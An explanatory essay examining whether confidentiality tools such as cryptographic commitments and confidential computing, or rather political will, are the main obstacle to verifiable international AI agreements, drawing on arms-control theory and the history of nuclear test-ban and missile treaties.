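# Is privacy-preserving technology the binding constraint on international AI agreements?

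## What the claim says and what would make it true

An international AI agreement is a deal between two or more states to follow common rules for building or using artificial intelligence (AI). States might promise to report their largest projects, to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, or not to build some kinds of system. Each will want to know whether the others are keeping their promises, but the evidence is inside company data centres and government networks that their owners don't want to open to rivals. Some researchers think that cryptography and secure hardware could solve this problem, and that the lack of these tools is the main obstacle to serious agreements. Others think that governments don't yet want such agreements enough, and that better tools would change little until they do.

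Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every large training run. Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and a large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. If the United States declares ten runs, China will want to know whether the descriptions are true and whether there was an eleventh. Chinese inspectors could learn a good deal by visiting the data centres and reading the code and logs. But they could also leave with a copy of a finished model, the training methods that put it ahead of its Chinese competitors, or the knowledge that one of the buildings does work for American intelligence. The Chinese government has the same worries about American inspectors. If both governments refuse inspections, each has to rely on the other's declarations.

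*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares such situations to the prisoner's dilemma. Both governments would rather both keep the deal than both break it. But neither wants to be the only one keeping it, and neither can hold the other to it without a way to detect a breach.

### Who checks whom, and what has to stay secret

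Verification means any process by which the parties to an agreement check whether the others comply. In terms borrowed from computer security, the Prover is the party showing that it complies, and the Verifier is the party checking. In the example, each government is both. The Verifier could also be an international body, and the Prover will often be a government answering for private companies on its territory. Verification includes detecting violations but not punishing them. In nuclear matters, for instance, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and the UN Security Council decides how to respond to violations.

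*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four checks: that the declared models and outputs came from the declared process; that they have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test; that declared jobs account for all the activity in known data centres; and that no data centre or scattered stock of chips remains hidden. A cheater would target whichever check is easiest to beat, so a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

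There are several kinds of secrets. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and make up the finished model. A thief who copies them has the model without having paid for it. Training code and training data are trade secrets of similar importance. Customer data includes whatever people and firms have typed into the system. Chip locations are sensitive because a military that depends on its chips will not want to give a rival a list of targets. Armies and intelligence agencies also run computing jobs whose very existence may be secret.

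The Verifier also has secrets to protect. Harack (2026), the Oxford report's lead author, points out in the Lawfare article *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A Prover who has seen the test could also train a model to pass it, which would defeat the test's purpose.

Arms-control scholars call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because information that shows compliance can also expose a state's weaknesses or secrets. According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information a check reveals along with the relevant part, and what the rival already knows. If foreign satellites and spies have already seen everything an inspection would reveal, the inspection does the host no harm.

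### The tools

Confidentiality tools are cryptography, secure hardware and related methods that let a Verifier check a claim without seeing the data behind it. Four of them come up often.

A cryptographic commitment is a short string, computed from a piece of data, that fixes the data without revealing it. The Prover gives the Verifier the string now. If the Prover discloses the data later, the Verifier recomputes the string and checks whether the two match. A Prover can also commit to a large archive of records and open only the few that the Verifier picks, so a small disclosure gives evidence about many records.

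A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a Prover could use one to show that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations without disclosing the model or the code. Writers on AI verification sometimes use the term more loosely for any access that leaks nothing sensitive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses it this way when describing secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and monitor them.

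Confidential computing uses chip features to run approved code on data the machine's operator cannot read. The code runs in a protected area called an enclave, and the chip can attest to what ran there. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already have these features. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic jointly inspected code, then ran it on private data from more than one of them.

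A mutually verified data centre is a facility that the parties build and guard together, where they can run compliance checks on secret data that neither side can remove. Harack and colleagues still list a roadmap for building one as an open research task.

Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that combines these pieces. While an American data centre trains a model, its hardware produces commitments to the code, the data and the weights. These could come from confidential-computing features or from a network tap, a device on the data centre's cables that records or fingerprints what passes through. Later the Americans bring the real data to the shared facility. Computers there recompute the commitments, which would expose a substitution, and then run China's tests. Both governments learn the verdict without the Americans revealing their weights or the Chinese revealing their tests.

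Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to bet on current confidential computing against a determined great power. The scheme also requires both sides to inspect the hardware in all the relevant data centres and keep monitoring it, because otherwise a state could tamper with the machines that issue the commitments. Confidentiality tools therefore reduce what a foreign inspector learns, but a government that refuses to admit foreign inspectors at all cannot use this scheme.

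### What "binding constraint" means

A binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal, with everything else unchanged, would change the outcome. A traveller who lacks both a visa and a ticket still can't travel after getting only one of them, so neither is the binding constraint on its own. AI agreements may be in the same position. If rival governments don't want a deal and also have no acceptable way to check each other's compliance, a perfect verification tool alone would not lead to a treaty. If they came to want a deal but still had no acceptable way to check compliance, they would reach at best an unverified treaty.

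The answer can also differ between agreements. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify a project in which they pool resources towards a common goal. They think states could not yet verify detailed rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even then. On these estimates, new tools could be decisive mainly for the rules on data centres.

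Even for a specific agreement, people who call confidentiality tools the binding constraint may mean that the tools are necessary, that they are sufficient, or that they are the best use of additional research effort. Evidence about one of these claims may be nearly useless for judging another.

On one reading, privacy-preserving tools are **necessary**, so no agreement can come about without them. This requires both that states will not sign what they cannot verify and that they cannot verify without confidentiality tools. The first does not establish the second, and a counterexample to either refutes the claim in its general form. The Biological Weapons Convention counts against the first because it has no verification protocol, although Harack and colleagues explain this partly by the great powers' belief that secret violations would not seriously threaten them. States might not believe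 the same about an AI treaty.

Scher and Thiergart, in a report written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dispute the second link, arguing that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could count chips and set up cameras. Without any access to the code, they could also check a cap on the data flowing in and out of a group of chips, which would stop the group from joining a large training run. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage, all of which have precedents and need little new technology. They concede that nobody knows how well these would work, since much depends on how many people are in on a violation and how loyal they are.

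The necessity reading would gain support from a case in which rivals wanted a deal, considered every low-technology way of checking it, and rejected them all to protect their secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close. Harack and colleagues report that states held off for decades until they had solved verification. This supports the first link, that agreement depends on verification, but it is weak evidence on whether the solution had to be a confidentiality tool. The narrower claim that states need such tools for agreements covering military and intelligence computing is easier to believe.

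On the **sufficient** reading, agreements will follow once the tools exist. None of the researchers above says this outright, but anyone who cites a working demonstration as a reason to expect a treaty assumes something like it. Harack says only that if the United States and China agree to a treaty, they can verify it without giving up their secrets, and whether they will agree is the question in dispute.

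Cases where states had an adequate and tolerable way to check each other but still refused a deal count against sufficiency. Deals that followed soon after a new technique arrived, while the parties' interests stayed the same, would support it. Harack and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible. It isn't a clean test, because relations between Washington and Moscow were improving in the same years. The absence of an AI treaty now that Nvidia sells chips with confidential computing isn't a clean test either, since nobody designed those features to keep out a great power. A technical objection to sufficiency is that commitments and enclaves help check what a state has declared, but finding an undeclared training run is a different problem.

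The claim could also mean that privacy-preserving technology is the **best next use of effort**. This does not follow from the other two readings. A necessary tool may already have all the researchers it can use, and an unnecessary one may still bring a large benefit for little effort. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a good agreement requires both tolerable checks, with probability 0.5, and political will, with probability 0.1, and that the two are independent. The chance of an agreement is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Both are necessary, but adding 0.1 to the probability of political will raises the chance of an agreement to 0.10, while adding 0.1 to the probability of tolerable checks raises it only to 0.06.

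But the same money does not raise each probability by the same amount. If it could lift the odds of tolerable checks from 0.5 to 0.8, but the odds of political will only from 0.10 to 0.12, the chance of having both would be 0.08 if it were spent on checks and 0.06 if it were spent on politics. Testing this reading therefore requires comparing the costs, lead times and chance of technical success of privacy-preserving technology with those of advocacy and other verification research. Some of these quantities are very uncertain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports expert estimates for hardware-based checks between states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

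The case for the tools is stronger once lead time is considered. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the mechanisms they survey to need years of development, and a government that suddenly wants a treaty will not want to wait that long. The toy calculation may also understate the tools' importance by treating the two ingredients as independent, since Scher and Thiergart suggest that effective verification could itself help bring about agreements. Evidence that governments ignore cheap checks already available to them would weaken this case.

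### Who holds which position

Harack and the UN Scientific Advisory Board are typical of the first camp. Harack argues that privacy-preserving computation would let rival powers check each other without exposing their secrets, and that serious work on it should begin now. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that trusted and confidential ways of checking claims about advanced AI could help limit an arms race. Its brief treats the political challenges of its proposed reporting system as out of scope.

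The clearest statement of the second camp's view is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with AI safety researchers. Segerie argues that most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI, so extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research. He is writing about AI safety as a whole, of which verification is a small part. He and Harack directly disagree only about the best next use of effort.

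Both camps are small, and neither is disinterested. Segerie runs a think tank that does the kind of work he recommends, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly. On the other side, the same few people appear repeatedly. Harack, Baker, Scher and Robert Trager, the second author of the Oxford report, all took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN brief, and Scher is also an author of the Oxford report. Their agreement that verification is feasible is some evidence, but weaker than four independent publications would provide.

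Harack and colleagues take both positions. They write that demonstrating feasible verification may be crucial to unlocking international agreements, and that some earlier work judged AI verification politically infeasible without considering privacy-preserving technology. They close by saying that without the political will to build and install the machinery, AI computation will remain largely unverifiable. The two claims are consistent, but if both hold, governments will not pay for the machinery until they want a deal, and may not want a deal until they have seen it work.

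## What arms-control theory says about secrecy and agreement

Two rivals that each build a hundred more missiles often spend a great deal without either gaining an advantage. They could agree to build none, but states seldom make such agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state that isn't cheating could let foreign inspectors in. They think states refuse because of a transparency-security tradeoff. Inspections that would show a state is complying could also reveal information that a rival could use against it.

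### The model

In their model, a Verifier worries that a Prover will arm itself, and the two are in dispute over something divisible, such as territory or influence. In each round the Verifier either offers the Prover a share or takes a costly step against it, such as war, sanctions or a military build-up. The Prover chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then chooses whether to try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs something and may fail. Once an attempt succeeds, both sides know, and the Verifier has to offer better terms because the Prover has become more dangerous.

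The Verifier is more likely to notice an attempt before it succeeds if the Prover has let inspectors in. But the inspectors may also recruit informants, find targets or discover that the Prover's army is weaker than it looks. Inspections therefore improve the Verifier's prospects in a war or an arms race and weaken the Prover's.

A deal has to meet two conditions, the transparency requirement and the security requirement. Under the transparency requirement, the chance of detection must be high enough that cheating doesn't pay. For a deal without inspections, the condition, with some symbols changed, is

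δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλT − c

Here c is the cost of one attempt to arm, λ is its chance of success, and τ is the chance that the Verifier notices an attempt that hasn't succeeded. T is how much better off the Prover is when newly armed than when caught and punished. S is the two states' combined saving from the deal, and δ is how much they value the next round compared with this one. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating. The left-hand side is the saving from the deal multiplied by the chance that cheating ends it, so a larger τ makes the deal easier to keep.

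Under the security requirement, inspections must not reveal so much that the Verifier would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The Verifier can't make a binding promise to ignore what its inspectors see, so a Prover that expects it to exploit the information will keep inspectors out.

If there is no deal, the Prover stays closed and tries to arm. In the article's online appendix, Coe and Vaynman explain that it stays closed to avoid exposing itself in a conflict, not to hide the arming, which the Verifier expects anyway. A deal without inspections is possible when the Verifier can see enough with spies and satellites. When it can't, a deal is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating reveals no more than the Prover can safely show. The appendix also covers two states that both arm and both inspect, where a deal is impossible if the tradeoff is too severe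 for either state.

In this model, a deal would always be possible without a transparency-security tradeoff, however tempting it was to cheat. If monitoring is good enough, a Verifier that catches the Prover arming can respond as quickly as it could have with no deal, and until then both have saved what they would have spent on competing. A perfect confidentiality tool would remove the tradeoff, so in the model it would be sufficient for agreement.

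That conclusion depends on assumptions that rule out most of what people mean by a lack of political will. In the model, each state acts as a single decision-maker, and both know how costly a conflict would be. Competition always wastes something, so there is always a saving to share, and the states can divide it as they like by adjusting the terms of their dispute. Under these assumptions, the bargaining range, meaning the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, can be empty only because of a monitoring problem.

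### The evidence from three rivalries

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to American efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

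Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that there would have been no war without the tradeoff is harder to accept than their account of Iraq's motives. They report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it a separate reason to dislike permanent inspections. The inspections were dangerous to Saddam largely because Washington wanted him gone, so a different American policy might have eased the tradeoff as much as any new inspection method.

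Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories, however, could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Inspectors had managed to monitor Germany's forces after 1919, but Britain wouldn't accept similar inspections. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. The evidence for these motives is strong, because British officials stated the fears in internal papers.

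The Cold War cases are more mixed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers with extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. A few years later the two governments agreed to limits without inspections in SALT I, the first strategic arms limitation agreement. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. But they note in an appendix footnote that the Soviet Union also opposed the freeze because it would have left the Soviets behind in missile numbers. Vaynman later co-wrote a different explanation, in which the main change was that Soviet missiles had come to look less like Soviet space rockets.

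Their strongest example for confidentiality tools is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own plants. It later devised a sensor that scanned missiles leaving a Soviet factory and could tell a banned missile from a similar-looking permitted one without anyone opening the canister. Over the same years, however, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation in the forces. This change of mind was part of the reason inspections came to look less dangerous.

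The three rivalries show that secrecy often mattered and that officials knew it did, but not that it mattered most. Coe and Vaynman call the tradeoff the main impediment to arms control in their abstract and an important obstacle in their conclusion. Their evidence better supports the conclusion's wording. They write that the rivalries they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how many failed agreements secrecy explains.

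Their appendix answers the objection that domestic politics is to blame. They argue that hawks and doves disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter, so if inspections were safe, governments could adopt the level of inspection that satisfied the hawks. This reply works for hawks who would accept a well-inspected deal, but not for those who oppose the deal itself and cite verification because it is a respectable reason.

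### Where AI data centres fall

The tradeoff is worse for some technologies than others. To explain why, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) score 24 military technologies on two scales in *Dual Use Deception*. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. When it is low, the Verifier needs more access. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. When it is high, each inspection puts more unrelated secrets at risk.

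Long-range missiles after about 1970 were easy to recognise and had few uses, and the superpowers limited them. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear technology is isolated from most other military activity, so many states accepted intrusive inspections. Warships are easy to recognise but have many uses, and states checked limits on them with their own intelligence. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian technology and are widely used, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology has an arms-control agreement, the unverified Biological Weapons Convention.

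They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Military AI will look like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, and so many weapons and products will depend on it that states will refuse to allow such inspections. They suggest that governments agree on how they use AI instead of limiting what they possess, although a verifier would then learn of violations only after the damage was done.

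Their forecast concerns AI applications, not data centres. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their 24 cases, so their results don't directly cover computing hardware. A large data centre is easy to find, since it needs a big building, a great deal of power and cooling. But it is hard to tell what work is being done inside, because the same chips can train a chatbot or a targeting system, and switching between them needn't change anything visible from outside. Integration is also high. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He places the largest training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology.

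The score also depends on what an agreement limits. If it bans AI for choosing military targets, a Verifier would have to tell one use from another. If it requires states to declare every training run above a certain size, the Verifier would mainly have to learn how much computation took place, since the rule covers civilian and military runs alike. Low distinguishability then matters less, but high integration matters just as much, because the instruments still have to go into buildings full of unrelated secrets. The remaining difficulty is largely disclosure, which confidentiality tools address.

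States could avoid the disclosure problem by banning large data centres, since satellites could check much of the compliance. Coe and Vaynman discuss an interwar equivalent, a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. It would have been easier to check than a limit on military vehicles, but it would have deprived every economy of cars and lorries.

### Why better monitoring can mean better spying

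Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether better monitoring makes agreement easier depends on who controls the new technology and what the other side can learn about it.

Better unilateral monitoring, such as more and cheaper satellites, helps because the Verifier could already use its satellites to spy, so using them to check a treaty exposes nothing new. Better concealment can help or hurt, depending on whether the Prover uses it to protect unrelated secrets or to hide violations.

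For instruments that the Prover must admit to its own territory, the important property is what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that the two states can limit what the instrument collects and the Prover can confirm that the limit holds. An inspector offers little of it, because the host can confiscate his notes but can't check what he remembers. A fixed camera with a known resolution and line of sight offers more. AI tools that sift monitoring data offer very little, because states keep their algorithms secret and even the Verifier may not be able to explain what its own system has inferred. The Prover also no longer knows which details to hide, since a rival's AI might combine several harmless facts into a damaging one.

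Vaynman suspects that cameras and human observers may remain in use because everyone understands how much they reveal. She also suggests that rivals build monitoring tools together from the start, so that each knows the tools' limits. Rivals would also have to understand what confidentiality tools for AI can and cannot reveal. A cryptographic proof that leaks nothing is of little use to a government that distrusts the hardware running it.

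### A worked example

An original illustration, much simpler than the published model, helps separate the obstacles facing a state that is deciding whether to sign. Let G be its gain if both sides keep the deal, D a cheater's gain if nobody notices, P the penalty if caught, and d the probability of detection. Cheating yields (1 − d)D − dP on average, so it no longer yields a gain once d reaches d* = D/(D + P). The state loses k in security for each unit of detection, so it signs if G − k × d* is at least zero.

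With G = 10, D = 30 and P = 20, d* is 30/50, or 0.6. If k is 25, the state loses 15 from monitoring and turns down a deal worth 10. If a confidentiality tool cuts k to 10, the state loses 6 and signs, so secrecy is a binding constraint in this case.

Now suppose the state is ahead in the race and expects to win it. Restraint would then leave it worse off, and G might be −5. The state refuses even if k is zero. Or suppose G is 10 but a rival can hide enough chips to keep the probability of detection at 0.5 or below. Cheating then gains the rival at least 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5 on average, so the risk of detection doesn't deter it, and reducing k again would not help.

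Even when a confidentiality tool would make a deal possible, another change might too. In the case with k = 25, the state would also sign if G rose to 15, perhaps because an accident had frightened its leaders, or if P rose to 45, which would lower d* to 0.4 and the cost of monitoring to 10. Secrecy, weak motivation and weak penalties are then all binding constraints.

### Objections from politics

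Coe and Vaynman's model has no case in which G is negative for a state and nothing can compensate that state. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the problem now lies in how much leaders believe they would gain from a deal. Writing about nuclear weapons in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024), for the university's Perry World House, he argues that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before anyone can usefully ask how to enforce it, and that today's great powers don't seem to be.

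He gives two main reasons. Leaders don't believe that failing to agree will do them much harm, and it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to convince their Cold War predecessors. Each government also fears that if it looks eager, its rivals will demand concessions elsewhere. Neither reason concerns what inspectors might see, so governments that reason this way would turn down even a perfectly private inspection. His essay is short and doesn't test these claims against cases, and applying them to AI is an analogy.

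Technical work can come before political agreement, so Weisiger's order of events need not always hold. Daley gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ideas that negotiators later used in the verification system of the nuclear test ban treaty, although he notes that the group worked within existing arms-control institutions. For AI, he starts from a narrow agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and neither limits its own development. He assumes, without trying to show, that both want the early warning. He concedes that a state that expected a lasting, decisive lead would have no reason to join.

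Even with that assumption, Daley thinks better technology may fail to bring the two sides together, because the obstacles reinforce each other. A Prover that fears spying restricts the data it hands over. The Verifier is then less sure of compliance, and domestic opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more intrusive access, which increases the Prover's fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because software that detects a banned training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power from routine compliance reports.

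In the worked example, d* follows from D and P, but Daley, drawing on the historian of verification Nancy Gallagher, argues that governments don't set the standard this way. Scientists can estimate how large an explosion a seismometer will miss, but politicians decide how much remaining risk is "adequate". In 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban and Moscow offered three, and neither number came from a seismologist. If a new tool cuts k from 25 to 15, monitoring at d = 0.6 costs 9 and the state would sign. If opponents then persuade the Verifier to insist on d = 0.8, the cost rises to 12 and the state would again refuse.

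As a remedy, Daley proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the Verifier collected, kept and passed on. This extends Vaynman's demonstrable control from a single instrument to a whole agreement. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that filterability would work against a hostile state. He also wants jointly trusted experts to test claims that cheating is possible, which would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical doubt whenever a deal is close. He expects both measures to slow the loop but not end it.

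### Telling the obstacles apart

A model such as Coe and Vaynman's shows that secrecy alone can stop two states from making a deal that would benefit both. Whether any two real governments are in that position depends on G, k and the other values, which are beliefs held inside governments that researchers can rarely observe. A government would probably refuse inspectors if k were large, but also if G were negative. Stated positions are unreliable too. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have found unsafe, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad.

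A government's behavior is more informative when secrecy is not at stake. Coe and Vaynman expect states to make deals when they can already monitor each other well enough from outside. A government that rejects limits its rivals could check with satellites or public records must have a reason other than secrecy. A government that accepts such limits and objects only to on-site inspections is much more likely to change its mind if offered a tool that protects confidentiality.

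## What past arms-control treaties show about secrecy and politics

Supporters of verification technology for AI often cite nuclear treaties as precedents. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that seismic sensors allowed states to ban nuclear testing and that an X-ray scanner enabled the missile treaty of 1987. The records of those two treaties and four other efforts partly support this view. This section covers whether secrecy was an obstacle in each case, whether a tool or procedure removed it, and whether an agreement followed.

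### Nuclear testing

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Other countries can detect explosions in the air or under water from far away, but they detect deep underground explosions mainly through seismic waves, which resemble those of an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union.

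Soviet negotiators said that the inspectors would be spies, and they had some reason to think so. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, note that President Eisenhower saw inspections as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who made the decision on inspections, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered his country's relative weakness. Fear of such exposure is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory.

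The dispute narrowed to the number of inspections each year. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, trace the American figure to poor early estimates. In 1958 scientists from both blocs agreed on a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which they thought could identify 90% of underground events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to look into the rest, which the Soviets put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The next year Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both the sensitivity of the network and the strength of the signals.

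In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. Worried about detection, it also raised its spending on basic seismology from about $0.7 million a year to the roughly $18 million that an expert panel recommended. By 1962 the new data suggested that only 10 to 15 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union would be both large enough to matter and hard to identify.

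The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections and then, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, to seven in February 1963. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. A newspaper story from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), describes a British and American offer believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

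The Soviet Union proposed three inspections in 1960, withdrew the offer in late 1961, complaining of "NATO spies", and a year later suggested two or three. Better measurement had helped narrow the gap between the two sides from 17 inspections to one or two. But in July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would allow no inspections, according to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

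The negotiators also had something close to a confidentiality tool. In 1962 a group of American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, called "black boxes", that could record tremors on Soviet soil without foreign staff living there. Moscow liked the idea and offered to let foreigners help install them. Washington wanted at least seven stations, and Moscow would accept three. The larger disagreement was that Moscow wanted the boxes to replace inspections, while Washington wanted both. The boxes could have protected Soviet secrets but would not always have shown what caused an ambiguous signal.

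Agreement on the number of inspections probably would not have produced a comprehensive test ban. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the country needed "an energetic test program in all environments" to stay ahead. Inspections could not have resolved that objection. Richards and Zavales think the Senate would have lacked the votes for a comprehensive ban even if Khrushchev had accepted an American number. The three governments settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left underground testing legal and had no verification provisions, since each side could detect tests elsewhere with its own instruments. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued on a large scale. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers conducted more than 1,500 underground tests.

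Seismology kept improving. Underground explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes with equally strong deep waves, so comparing the two kinds of wave usually distinguishes explosions from earthquakes. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, without the network of foreign posts. If Soviet secrecy had been the only obstacle, a ban should have followed within a few years, but the governments returned to the subject only briefly in the late 1970s and did not begin full negotiations until 1994.

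This is the closest thing in the record to an experiment on the question, though an imperfect one. The 1963 standard concerned explosions that American experts put at roughly 20 kilotons. Verifying a complete ban requires detecting smaller ones too, and opponents could still argue that a cheater might muffle a test in a large cavern. The new methods would also have needed better stations around Eurasia. Seismology had greatly reduced the secrecy problem without ending it, and neither superpower seemed eager to use the opportunity.

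Scientists kept preparing to monitor a nuclear test ban even though governments had not agreed on one. The Group of Scientific Experts, which the Geneva disarmament conference set up in 1976, moved from reviewing research to running worldwide trials of seismic monitoring. According to Ringdal (1996), its third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. The planners then modelled the treaty's other sensor networks on the seismic one.

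This early work probably saved years once governments wanted a test ban. But the group had been meeting since the 1970s, so its work doesn't explain why governments wanted one in the 1990s. By then the Cold War was over. The Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan closed in 1991, and the United States carried out its last test in 1992. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) records that 156 states supported a negotiating mandate in December 1993.

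Inspections remained sensitive, and China in particular worried about spying. Negotiators responded by requiring 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve an inspection and by letting the host shield unrelated secrets. India still blocked consensus because of wider disarmament questions. The talks ended without unanimity in August 1996, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by a vote the next month (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026).

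The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works. By mid-2025, 301 of its 321 planned stations had been installed, according to the CTBTO (2025), which runs it. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* credits the network with detecting all six of North Korea's declared tests. But the treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it. Eight of them never have, and one has withdrawn its ratification. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed.

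The ninth is Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an anniversary article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains the withdrawal as an attempt to match the American position, a motive unrelated to what sensors or inspectors might reveal.

American senators who voted against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 cited the limits of verification and concerns about the reliability of the country's own warheads. Their vote also blocked the treaty's strongest check, on-site inspections, which can begin only after the treaty enters into force. Even so, countries have conducted fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. A treaty that is not in force can still support restraint, at least while the main powers see little need to test.

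### The 1987 missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It let the United States keep inspectors at the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for up to 13 years. According to Coe and Vaynman, CargoScan, the X-ray machine Fist refers to, distinguished permitted missiles from similar-looking banned ones by their diameter, without exposing the more sensitive parts of the design.

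CargoScan probably did not produce the agreement. The two governments signed the treaty in December 1987 and it took effect in June 1988, but the scanner began operating only in 1990. Even then, Soviet officials sent some missiles out unscanned during a dispute over its use. The treaty also gave inspectors a simpler method, which was to have a few canisters opened each year. At most, the prospect of a scanner reassured negotiators and senators that they could deal with a known ambiguity.

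The political obstacles took longer to clear. President Reagan proposed eliminating these missiles in November 1981. Perkovich writes in *No Losers*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that the idea came from Richard Perle, a hawkish Pentagon official, when the administration needed to appear interested in arms control to win money for new weapons. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made any missile deal conditional on limits to American missile defence. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and the treaty was ready within ten months.

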